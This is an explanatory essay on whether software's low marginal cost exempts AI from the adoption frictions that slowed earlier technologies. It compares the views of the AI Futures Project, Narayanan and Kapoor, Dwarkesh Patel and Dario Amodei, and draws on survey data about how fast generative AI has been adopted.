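# Low marginal cost, friction and forecasts of AI takeoff

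## Marginal cost, diffusion and the forecast errors in question

The marginal cost of a good is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as one more car, one more copy of a program, or one more hour of work by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. This cost is very low for software, which matters in a dispute about how fast AI will change the world. People who forecast new technologies have often expected results too soon because they left out the time it takes to build, install, reorganize and get approval. Some argue that AI is an exception, since software costs almost nothing to copy and generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code on request) has spread at record speed. Others answer that economic effects still depend on physical capital, organizations and regulation, and some take a position between the two.

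### The first copy and the next one

A producer's fixed cost is what it must spend before it can sell anything, and it stays the same however many units it makes. Goods differ greatly in their mix of fixed and marginal costs. The open textbook chapter *Information Economy* compares a sandwich with a newspaper. Each sandwich costs about as much to make as the one before it, whereas the first copy of a newspaper costs far more than any later one.

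The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian built a theory of digital business on this difference. They define information as anything a computer can encode as a stream of bits, and write in *Information Rules* (1999) that "information is costly to produce but cheap to reproduce." If a program costs F to develop and each copy costs c, the average cost of n copies is F/n + c. When c is close to zero, the average keeps falling as new users arrive, and the seller loses almost nothing by giving away another copy.

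Textbooks often assume a marginal cost of zero because it keeps the algebra simple. The assumption is usually false for physical goods, since nearly every factory has limited capacity. Varian (2001) writes in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* that zero marginal cost is the ordinary case for information goods. He says computer chips come close, since a plant can cost several billion dollars but each additional chip costs a few dollars.

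Like other software, a trained AI model is expensive to produce, but the result is a file that whoever holds it can copy for almost nothing. Running a copy has a further cost because it occupies processors for as long as it works. Researchers call running a trained model "inference" and the computing capacity it uses "compute". AI therefore has two marginal costs, one for an additional copy and one for an additional hour of work, and conclusions about the first may not apply to the second.

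*Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2017), a review of the field, lists five costs that digital technology lowers: the costs of searching for information, replicating a good, transporting it, tracking what individuals do, and verifying whom one is dealing with. The list does not include the costs of retraining a workforce, rebuilding a workplace or getting a regulator's approval.

### Friction, adoption and diffusion

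Retraining, rebuilding and approval are examples of friction, which is anything that delays or limits the use of a technology that already works. Early writing about the internet used the word more narrowly. Bill Gates wrote of "friction-free capitalism" in 1995, a phrase that Bakos and Brynjolfsson quote in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*. The friction he meant was the cost of finding a trading partner and doing business with them. Removing that cost from a market can leave every other kind of friction in place.

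A friction-driven forecast error occurs when a forecast is too fast because it left out friction. The technology must have worked by the predicted date, but its use or its effects must have come later. Predicting a machine that nobody manages to build is a different mistake, and cheap copying has no bearing on it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical software company Epic, that looked accurate when the company validated it but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The model's inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. A forecaster who had expected hospitals to benefit quickly might have blamed them for adopting the tool slowly,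 when in fact the tool did not work.

Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to start using a technology, and diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy that results from many such decisions. Economists have traditionally measured diffusion by the share of potential adopters who have adopted by a given date. As Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, explain, that share tends to follow an S-shaped curve, for which the usual formula is the logistic:

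L(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the share that adopts in the long run, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the curve's position in time. Adoption grows fastest when the share reaches half of K. In its early years the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so early data on a new technology give little information about K.

Economists have several explanations for the slow start. One is that firms hold back because they lack information, which they get only from firms that have already adopted. Another is that firms differ in what adoption would cost or earn them, and those with the most to gain adopt first. A free copy reduces the benefit a firm needs to justify adoption under the second explanation, but does much less for a firm that is waiting to learn from another firm's experience.

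Counting adopters also leaves out the intensity of use, meaning how much each adopter uses the technology, for example as a share of working hours. A company counts as an adopter whether one employee uses the new tool or all of them do. Comin and Mestieri use payment cards to show how intensity can be included. The number of card transactions per person equals the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder, and either factor can lag behind the other. They also express differences in use as a lag in years. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years, even though Uruguay had already adopted electricity.

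The omission matters for income. In an earlier study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Mestieri found that intensity of use varied more across countries than adoption did, and that it accounted for around 40 percent of the variation in income per head. This is a reason to distrust a count of users alone, but the estimate depends on their growth model and compares countries with one another, so it does not predict what rising intensity would do within a single economy.

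### What a forecast can be about

AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities, and perhaps the economy, grow much faster than before because AI speeds up its own improvement. Writers disagree about how far the economy belongs in the definition, so two people could agree on every event of the coming decades and still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast. The online catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen versions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff speed by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to an intellect far beyond that of all humanity combined. He calls the takeoff fast if this takes days or less and slow if it takes decades or more. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Tobias Baumann would track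 the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for.

It helps to ask whether a forecast concerns what AI can do, how much people use it, or what it changes in the economy. For example, GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam takers, which is a fact about capability. A review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the next steps: someone must build a legal research tool on top of the model, and then law firms must adopt it in large numbers. Whether clients then pay less, or lawyers do different work, is a further question. The exam score doesn't show whether any of this will happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it hardly even measures the ability to practise law, since the exam rewards recall of subject matter.

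Economic models of AI also treat these matters separately. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, has one module that turns investment into computing resources, another that uses those resources to determine which tasks AI can automate, and a third that turns automation into output, part of which is reinvested in AI. It represents friction as adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand the stock of chips or other capital quickly. It treats workers much more crudely, assuming either that everyone AI displaces moves smoothly to another task or that they all leave the labour force for good.

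Even a careful forecast can leave out friction because of how it defines its terms. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if the necessary changes to workflows would be profitable and would take less than a year in an organization that made them a priority. One of its measures of economic takeoff is the time that growth in gross domestic product (GDP) takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year. Davidson says that his measures of impact leave out various possible delays, so reading them as calendar dates for the economy adds an assumption he did not make.

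Davidson also explains how AI's economic effects can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Even if AI improves quickly, its effects will be slow if regulation and safety concerns keep it out of most workplaces and these obstacles ease only over decades. The effects could instead grow faster than capabilities if more advanced systems face shorter delays than earlier ones did. In his growth model, with technology and the stock of physical capital held fixed, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials of a house.

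People who expect very fast progress in AI itself can accept this. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could take over most or all AI research and so compress years of advances into months or less. But they accept that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance take time.

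### What a free licence saves

Cheap copying does little to lower the cost of adopting an AI tool when most of that cost comes from fitting the tool to the job. Suppose that a licence costs a firm 240 dollars a year per worker, and that connecting the tool to the firm's records, rewriting procedures and training staff costs another 4,760 dollars per worker. The first year then costs 5,000 dollars per worker, and a free licence would cut that by 4.8 percent. If the fitting cost only 10 dollars per worker, the total would be 250 dollars, and a free licence would cut it by 96 percent.

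The firm pays for the fitting once and for the licence every year, so the licence makes up more of the total cost over a longer period. In the expensive case, a free licence saves 1,200 dollars out of 5,960 over five years, about 20 percent, but the firm must still find the other 4,760 dollars at the start. Money is not always the obstacle either, since a cheaper licence does not shorten an eighteen-month official review.

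Varian gives a real example of the expensive case, from a study of enterprise resource planning systems, the software large companies use to run their accounts, stock and orders. Installing one cost eleven times the purchase price of the software, because of consultants, retraining and infrastructure upgrades. If the software had been free, the buyer would have saved only 8 or 9 percent of the total. Varian does not name the study, and these systems are notoriously hard to install, so the figure shows only that such cases exist. A chatbot that an employee opens in a browser is much closer to the ten-dollar end. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even when such a product is available instantly, people need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong.

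Cheap copying protects a forecast only from the frictions it removes. Anyone who claims that AI is exempt from the old error therefore has to name the friction and show that a low marginal cost removes it. AI may also be able to do much of the fitting, which economists call co-invention, but that is a separate claim about what AI can do, and it needs its own evidence.

A friction that technology does remove may also come back. In the early years of the commercial internet, many economists expected that easy comparison would lower prices and shrink the differences between sellers. Goldfarb and Tucker's review finds that online prices for books and compact discs were indeed substantially lower than prices in shops, but that the differences between sellers persisted. Sellers had good reason to make comparison hard again. Retailers of memory chips drew customers in with a low price on a comparison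 site and then showed them more expensive products, while other sellers hid the shipping fee until the last page.

The test applies inside AI laboratories too. Cheap copying plainly removes the wait for trained people. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that starting millions of copies of an AI system costs far less than training millions of employees. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But they also identify at least four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. More copies do not supply more chips for experiments, and they may duplicate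 one another's work. Copying alone also does not shorten a training run, which can take three months or more, although a developer might avoid part of that wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

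## The case for an exemption, the case against, and the view between them

The AI Futures Project, a research group, argues for the exemption while acknowledging the frictions. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass the people who built them. Two weeks later Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which makes a very different case, and the group replied later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The two sides have debated several times, on good terms, but still disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between them.

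### Spreading past the institutions

In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a prediction tool had to buy one made for the purpose. According to the AI Futures Project, the medical director spent long hours in meetings, the hospital paid the vendor millions of dollars and hired experts to connect the tool to its systems, and the doctors went to training sessions. Today a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type it into ChatGPT. One of the group's members, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues use language models regularly. They already owned the phones and computers and did not have to wait for a committee.

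Few people could have used the older tools on their own, because installing one or interpreting its output took a specialist. A language model accepts requests in plain English and can switch from a legal brief to a spreadsheet without being reprogrammed. The group therefore calls AI "near-trivial to integrate" into many kinds of work, where people could consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

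If users can act alone, cautious organizations no longer hold back everyone else. The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative users, such as hospitals and courts, and that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted obscene messages for hours after an untested update. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it once it returned. The episode shows that a large company will release AI with little testing and that many users will keep using it after it fails. It is weaker evidence about work in which one mistake can kill a patient.

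Narayanan and Kapoor object that most AI users spend only a small part of the working day using it. The group replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also cites April 2025 press reports that the Trump administration might have taken its tariff formula from a chatbot. The government denies this, but if a staffer did so, one session was enough. The group suggests that what people will pay is a simpler measure, and spending on AI is growing at a historic rate. But a tariff formula is not a typical product, and for most jobs the amount of work AI does depends on how long people use it.

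The group does not worry much about slow adopters. It remarks that some government archives still resist computers, while the politicians several levels above them won office through their skill with Twitter. *AI 2027* also requires fewer adopters than an economist might expect. Its events depend on the AI laboratories, the government and the military, and the laboratories can start using a new model immediately.

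The group concedes that AI will meet more barriers in industry, where people have to build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help there too. Once the laboratories have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, they could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. In 2025 the group expected the self-improvement loop that leads to superintelligence to begin within two to ten years, and it says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about this loop. Without the loop, the case for an exemption depends on how doctors, lawyers, programmers and officials use chatbots.

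### Patel's comparison with hiring

If AI needs so little fitting, firms should already be using it for most office work, and they are not. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and executives on a podcast, concludes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the models are not yet good enough. He calls the usual explanation, that new technologies take time to spread, "cope".

Patel compares AI with a new employee. He imagines a drop-in remote worker, a hypothetical system to which a firm could assign a computer-based job as it would to a new hire. The system could read all of the firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is a gamble. Patel likens it to what economists call a lemons market, one like the used-car trade, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. But a firm that has found one good AI worker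 can start another copy.

Patel also borrows a question from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. Byrnes answers that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever they do. Definitions of AGI vary, but Patel's example is a system that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

In Patel's view, present models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply missed what makes people worth employing, which is that they can learn a task from a few corrections. Each laboratory prepares its slides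 differently, and it is not worth building a separate training pipeline for each such task.

Patel agrees with the AI Futures Project that a sufficiently capable AI would need little fitting but, unlike the Project, he thinks today's models need a great deal. He calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term", and he expects actual AGI within a decade or two. His comparison therefore supports an exemption only for systems that do not yet exist.

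### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They compare it to electricity and the internet and call all three "normal", though they do not mean mild. Their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, uses "AI as normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, questions whether "normal" would still fit if AI took most decisions out of the hands of Apple's Tim Cook, as its author understands Narayanan to expect.

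That September, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They noticed that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, and told these new sympathizers that they might have misunderstood it. The essay predicts slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, and does not predict that capabilities will hit a wall, so neither a disappointing model nor a brilliant one is evidence for or against it.

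The argument starts from the long series of steps between a new capability and a change in society. AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, and every step takes time. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay divide the process into four stages, each with its own measure and limits. The last two stages make up diffusion.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
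|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation, which turns them into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between capability and reliability; the "last mile" to a working product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
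| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Herding is the most surprising entry. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. If that holds for AI, a large increase in machine-written papers might bring few new ideas. The AI Futures Project replies that AI research is moving very fast by every measure, and that conformity is a risk in any field. Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so settling this dispute would change little.

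Innovation is slow because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably, and customers pay for reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI companies now put more effort into products and helping customers use them. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on recommendations for applying pesticide. A drop-in remote worker would not need this support, so the practice is some evidence that adapting AI to a job still takes skilled labour. Sending engineers might also speed up that adaptation.

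Early adoption depends on individuals, who change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Adaptation is much less certain because it often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though failing to modernize it does enormous and obvious harm. Better equipment has existed for a long time, and making it cheaper to copy would not have sped up its adoption.

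The stages also affect one another. Narayanan says in his slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it. If so, slow adoption would slow invention. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement for more than two decades, because their developers could not let them practise freely on public roads. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It attributes the long delay to how much data AI needed, and says future systems may need far less.

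This is a good reply on learning, but it leaves out testing. An examiner can pass a teenager after one short drive because society has long experience of teenage drivers. A new kind of driver has no such record, so someone must still measure how often it crashes, however quickly it learns.

Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the point about devices people already own. "Deployment is not diffusion," they write, meaning that a company can put a feature in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight without those people making much use of it. They describe how people came to the internet in the 1990s. Computers were expensive at first, so people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house and had some practice by the time they bought a machine. Connections were slow and there were few websites, and people learned while both improved.

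AI lacks this gradual introduction. People can try a new use as soon as they hear of it and have to decide whether to bother, which makes AI feel like a flood even if they usually decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they say it removed only one of several delays and did not shorten the learning curves or speed up the slow changes in organizations.

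Their broadest claim is that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so no system can escape them by improving its own design. They add that earlier technology has already sped up much of the work AI does well, and that regulation and other outside constraints protect the parts that are still slow. A weak link is a step that other steps cannot replace and that therefore limits the speed or output of the whole. If an office needs a day to draft an application and a year to have it approved, a machine that drafts it in one second saves only a day.

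*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, grants that impacts may arrive gradually at first but argues that it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since an S-shaped curve starts slowly however high it later climbs. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about outside limits is a reason to expect delays later on as well, so a critic has to show that AI will remove those limits or get around them.

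A harder problem is that their thesis is difficult to test. They call it almost tautological and as much a prescription as a prediction. When members of the AI Futures Project ask them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

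### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Amodei thinks that loop is under way and that friction is real. He defended both views in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He describes one fast exponential in the models' capability and another, downstream of it, in their spread through the economy. He expects that spread to be much faster than for any previous technology but "not infinitely fast".

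His evidence for speed is the revenue of his own company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Revenue grew from nothing to 100 million dollars in 2023, to 1 billion in 2024 and to 9 or 10 billion in 2025, and he says it grew by another few billion in January 2026 alone. He admits that this growth must slow eventually, since the economy is only so large.

His evidence for friction comes from customers, who tell him that a firm has to change its security permissions before the AI can work and rewrite the old program that checks its code before release. He says the model could do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to, and that takes time too.

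Amodei has a hunch that within one to three years AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he is about 90 percent sure that it will within ten. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later. He can imagine a delay of up to five years, but he doubts it will be that long.

Anthropic's spending shows that Amodei takes the uncertainty seriously. Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so in early 2026 the company had to choose its computing capacity for 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach 1 trillion dollars at the end of 2027, and Amodei could order capacity to match. But he says the company would go bankrupt if it had ordered that much and growth came a year late or ran at fivefold. He has therefore ordered less than his own forecast of the technology would justify. An executive who thought AI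 was exempt from friction would have less reason to hold back, although he might still doubt the technical forecast or expect competitors to take the revenue.

Others share Amodei's high opinion of the models but expect much less from them. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and says this does not come from pessimism about what AI can do. It adds that market prices do not imply a very rapid transformation, although traders know about AI. After thirty years, an economy that grows by 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent is about 16 percent larger, which is a large gain but not a takeoff. The view between the two camps therefore covers a wide range of forecasts, with Amodei's near the fast end.

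### Argument and reply

Patel put the hiring comparison to Amodei. He said that employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages and go through the trouble of recruiting all the time. An AI that could do the same work should be easier to hire than a person, he argued, so diffusion cannot explain why firms do not hire it.

Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. It is very easy for a developer to set up, and he sees no reason why a developer at a large company should start using it later than one at a startup. Yet startups and individual enthusiasts adopt such products many months before a large enterprise that sells food, for example. At the large firm, the tool has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and someone has to provide it to everyone. Executives who do not follow AI closely have to decide that it is worth spending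 50 million dollars. They then have to explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how 3,000 developers will get the tool.

He said that large firms were nonetheless adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt anything, and that some were taking shortcuts around their purchasing rules to get it. They had been slower to buy access to Anthropic's models through an API. A more useful product therefore seems to shorten the approval process but not eliminate it. Amodei expects the same of AGI, which he thinks will be very compelling but not infinitely so.

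Patel accepted that this would cause a slight slowdown. He said he mainly disagreed with people who say that the capabilities have already arrived and only diffusion is holding them up. Amodei does not hold that view. He said, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," and added that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know. The two men agreed that present models fall short of a drop-in remote worker, but they still disagreed about how long firms would take to adopt one.

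They also disagreed about what was missing. Patel said he had tried for years to build AI tools for his own business, for tasks that involve only reading and writing text. Asked to pick the best clips from a transcript, a model does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't help it improve over the months as he could an employee, so he still hires people. Amodei answered that programmers rarely complain about this, because a coding model reads all the existing code at the start and so quickly learns what a new engineer might need six months to pick up. Patel thought programming was unusual because the code is a written record of what the job requires, and few other jobs have one.

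Amodei saw a good chance that AI developers would solve learning on the job within a year or two, and he thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might come without it. Patel had guessed in December that learning at a human level would take another five to ten years.

Finally, Patel said that if AI had made programmers so productive, he would expect a surge of new software, and he did not see one. He also cited a study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although the tools had made them about 20 percent less productive. Amodei said the gain was unmistakable inside Anthropic. He estimated that coding models now made the work 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier.

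That estimate is his own and concerns a company that sells the tool. It is also modest, given that he says AI already writes 90 percent of the code in some places. He calls that figure a very weak criterion, because writing 90 percent of the lines is a far smaller achievement than doing 90 percent of an engineer's job.

### Does the comparison with hiring hold?

Patel's inference can be put as an inequality. Suppose that a firm takes on a worker when

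V − P > F

where V is the value of the work over the period the firm has in mind, P is what the firm pays for it, and F is the cost of the friction in getting started. Firms hire people constantly, so for people the inequality often holds. If an AI did equally valuable work for no more money and with less friction, it would hold for AI too. Where a firm declines to use AI, then, the AI's work must be worth less, or it must cost more, or it must meet more friction. Patel concludes that the work is worth less because he takes it as obvious that AI meets less friction than a new employee.

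An AI worker may not be easier to take on than a person. Hiring people involves plenty of friction, but firms have dealt with it for generations. They have personnel departments, standard contracts, insurance and a body of employment law, and everybody knows roughly what a new colleague may see and who is to blame if he makes a mistake. A firm hiring its thousandth employee has little of this left to set up, while one bringing in its first AI worker has to decide these matters from scratch. That work should shrink with experience, and shrink further as firms copy one another's rules, but in the meantime it can account for a delay of some years.

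The size of the decision matters too. In Amodei's illustration, $50 million for 3,000 developers comes to about $17,000 each, a small fraction of what most firms would pay another developer. A manager can often hire another developer within an approved budget, but a purchase for 3,000 people goes to the top of the company. This is partly because copying is so easy. A firm that can start thousands of identical workers at once has to consider that they could all make the same mistake.

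Byrnes's comparison with immigrants also leaves the question open. Immigrants arrive one by one and take jobs that employers designed for human beings, and even then an immigrant surgeon usually needs a local licence before she can operate. The comparison shows that a capable newcomer can find useful work quickly, but not how quickly an economy could absorb as many newcomers as it already has workers, which is closer to what forecasts of AI takeoff describe.

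Patel's comparison of wages with revenue has a similar weakness. He writes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that the revenue of AI laboratories is about one ten-thousandth of that. This understates the revenue, since 30 trillion dollars is only about 3,000 times what Anthropic alone took in during 2025. The gap had also been closing fast, since by Amodei's account Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold each year. Moreover, firms built up the workforce that earns these wages over decades, so a product a few years old could fall far short of that total even if it were very good. Revenue can rise because the models improve or because firms catch up with what the models could already do, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

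Comparing firms is more informative. Startups and large enterprises can buy the same version of Claude Code, so if the large ones start using it many months later, a lack of capability is unlikely to be the reason. Some of the difference may still come from the work, since a startup has less old code for the AI to handle. Amodei also sells the tool, so he has an interest in blaming his customers' procedures. But his example does show friction delaying the adoption of a tool that works.

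Patel's own business is good evidence on the other side. He needs no approval from a legal department or budget committee, he is keen to use AI, and the tasks involve only text. If a model still cannot take over a job under these conditions, friction is a poor explanation. Slow uptake is therefore strong evidence of missing capability only where friction is low. Missing capability explains why present models have not replaced video editors at a podcast, but that gives no reason to expect a large bank to adopt a capable AI as soon as one exists.

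### The exemption argument, premise by premise

Put together from what its defenders say, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can use AI on devices and connections they already have, so its spread does not have to wait for them to buy and install equipment.
2. AI is so general, and so much like a human assistant, that fitting it to a particular job takes little work.
3. The keenest adopters determine how soon AI has large effects, and they do not have to wait for cautious institutions.
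4. Where slow steps remain, more capable AI will shorten them or find a way round them.
5. Therefore, once AI can do a kind of work, large effects will follow with little of the delay that held up earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept premise 1 as a statement about access, but deny that access was ever the main cause of delay. They reject premise 2 for most consequential work, where a product must be reliable and people must learn to use it. They dispute premise 3, arguing that the economy changes only when ordinary users and whole organizations do. They reject premise 4 most firmly, because they think many of the slow steps lie outside AI and improving AI does not remove them.

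Patel rejects premise 2 for today's models but accepts it for AGI. He hardly discusses the other premises, but his remark that diffusion would cause only a slight slowdown commits him to something close to the conclusion.

Amodei accepts premise 1. He also accepts premise 2 for individual developers, but thinks the fitting takes real work within a large firm. He accepts half of premise 3. He agrees that enthusiasts start first, but expects trillions in revenue only when large organizations follow. On premise 4, he expects AI to shorten many delays without eliminating them.

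The AI Futures Project accepts all four premises, with its reservation about factories and robots, but its forecast does not depend on them equally. If AI laboratories can produce superintelligence largely by themselves, whether a food company takes one year or five to approve a coding tool matters little to the forecast.

The numbered form suggests that a middle position can be coherent. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that AI fits easily into a programmer's day and that a regulator will take eighteen months to review a new drug. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a position is coherent. They regard their own view and that of *AI 2027* as two complete accounts of how technology affects society, and they warn that anyone who mixes them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Yet they also say that a reader may accept their economic argument without their argument about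 safety, so they do not require anyone to accept their whole view.

They have a stronger case if they mean that premise 4 cannot stay half true for long. If AI got steadily better at removing obstacles, it might eventually remove nearly all of them, and Amodei's position would then become the AI Futures Project's. If intelligence could never remove the important obstacles, the rapid diffusion he predicts would stall once the easy customers had signed up.

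### Where evidence can decide

Both camps cite the same adoption figures for opposite purposes. The AI Futures Project says AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that user counts mix trivial uses with important ones, so a doctor who uses AI to transcribe dictated notes counts the same as one who consults it about a diagnosis. Figures on how intensively people use AI, broken down by task and result, would be more informative.

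Premise 1 also depends on running costs. The user owns the phone, but the computing happens in a data centre that somebody had to build. If a drop-in remote worker needs a lot of compute, a shortage of chips could limit its use even if its developer can copy it cheaply.

Of the frictions, Amodei and Patel disagree most about organizational change. AI might itself do much of the co-invention required. A model can already rewrite an old program that blocks a firm's new tool, but it is less clear whether AI can settle who is responsible for its mistakes or persuade a doubtful department head. The lag between startups and large firms should shrink with each generation of products if AI is taking over the co-invention, and stay about the same if the delay comes from how people reach agreement.

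Premise 4 is hardest to defend for physical and regulated steps. Amodei points out that the world still has not eradicated polio after having a vaccine for at least half a century, though he calls this the most difficult case and expects most uses of AI to spread more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor would regard polio as an extreme example of slow spread, which they see as common.

Researchers disagree about whether AI takeoff needs wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must learn from use in the world. If so, slow adoption would also slow the laboratories. The AI Futures Project thinks the laboratories can do most of what matters with their own models on their own computers. If it is right, a forecaster could badly misjudge how quickly hospitals, banks and factories adopt AI and still be right about the date of takeoff.

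## What the record adoption figures measure

The claim that generative AI has spread at record speed rests largely on one American survey. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper also estimated, from the same survey, that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all US work hours. People on either side of the dispute can accept both numbers, but they disagree about which is more useful for predicting how soon AI will change the economy.

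### The survey and its questions

The three economists added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults that began in 2020. It copies the structure, and where possible the wording, of the US government's monthly labour force survey. Qualtrics, a survey company, recruits the respondents from a panel of about 15 million people who answer questions for pay. The panel is not a random sample, so Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population by age, sex, education, income and several other traits. The economists weight the answers to correct the remaining differences. They received 5,014 responses in August 2024 and used 4,682, including 3,216 from people with jobs.

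Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Anyone who had never heard of it skipped the rest. People with jobs then answered yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A similar question covered use outside work. Users also reported how many days they had used it in the previous week and for how long.

Of the workers, 28.0 percent said they used AI for their jobs, 24.2 percent had done so in the previous week, and 10.6 percent had done so every workday. A larger share of adults, 32.7 percent, used AI outside work, but only 6.4 percent did so every day.

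The headline figure does not seem to be due to the choice of survey panel. People who take online surveys for money may like computers more than other people do, so Bick and colleagues put the same questions to a different company's panel in December 2024. In that panel, 40.7 percent of respondents used AI, according to a revised version of the paper. They also compared their results with a survey by the Pew Research Center, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT at some time, and Bick and colleagues found 29 percent later that year.

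The original estimate that 39 percent of adults used generative AI in August 2024 has since been revised. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which summarizes later work by the same economists, puts use in that month at 45 percent of adults and 33 percent of workers. By May 2026 the shares were 62 and 45 percent. Adult use therefore rose 17 points in the revised series. Comparing the original 39 percent with the new 62 percent gives a rise of 23 points because it counts the revision as growth.

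### The comparison with computers

Bick and colleagues could compare AI with the computer because government interviewers had asked workers in October 1984 whether they directly used a computer for their jobs. The economists counted years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC (August 1981), the opening of the internet to commercial traffic (April 1995) and ChatGPT (November 2022). About 20 percent of people used a computer after three years and about the same share used the internet after two, while generative AI reached 39 percent in two years.

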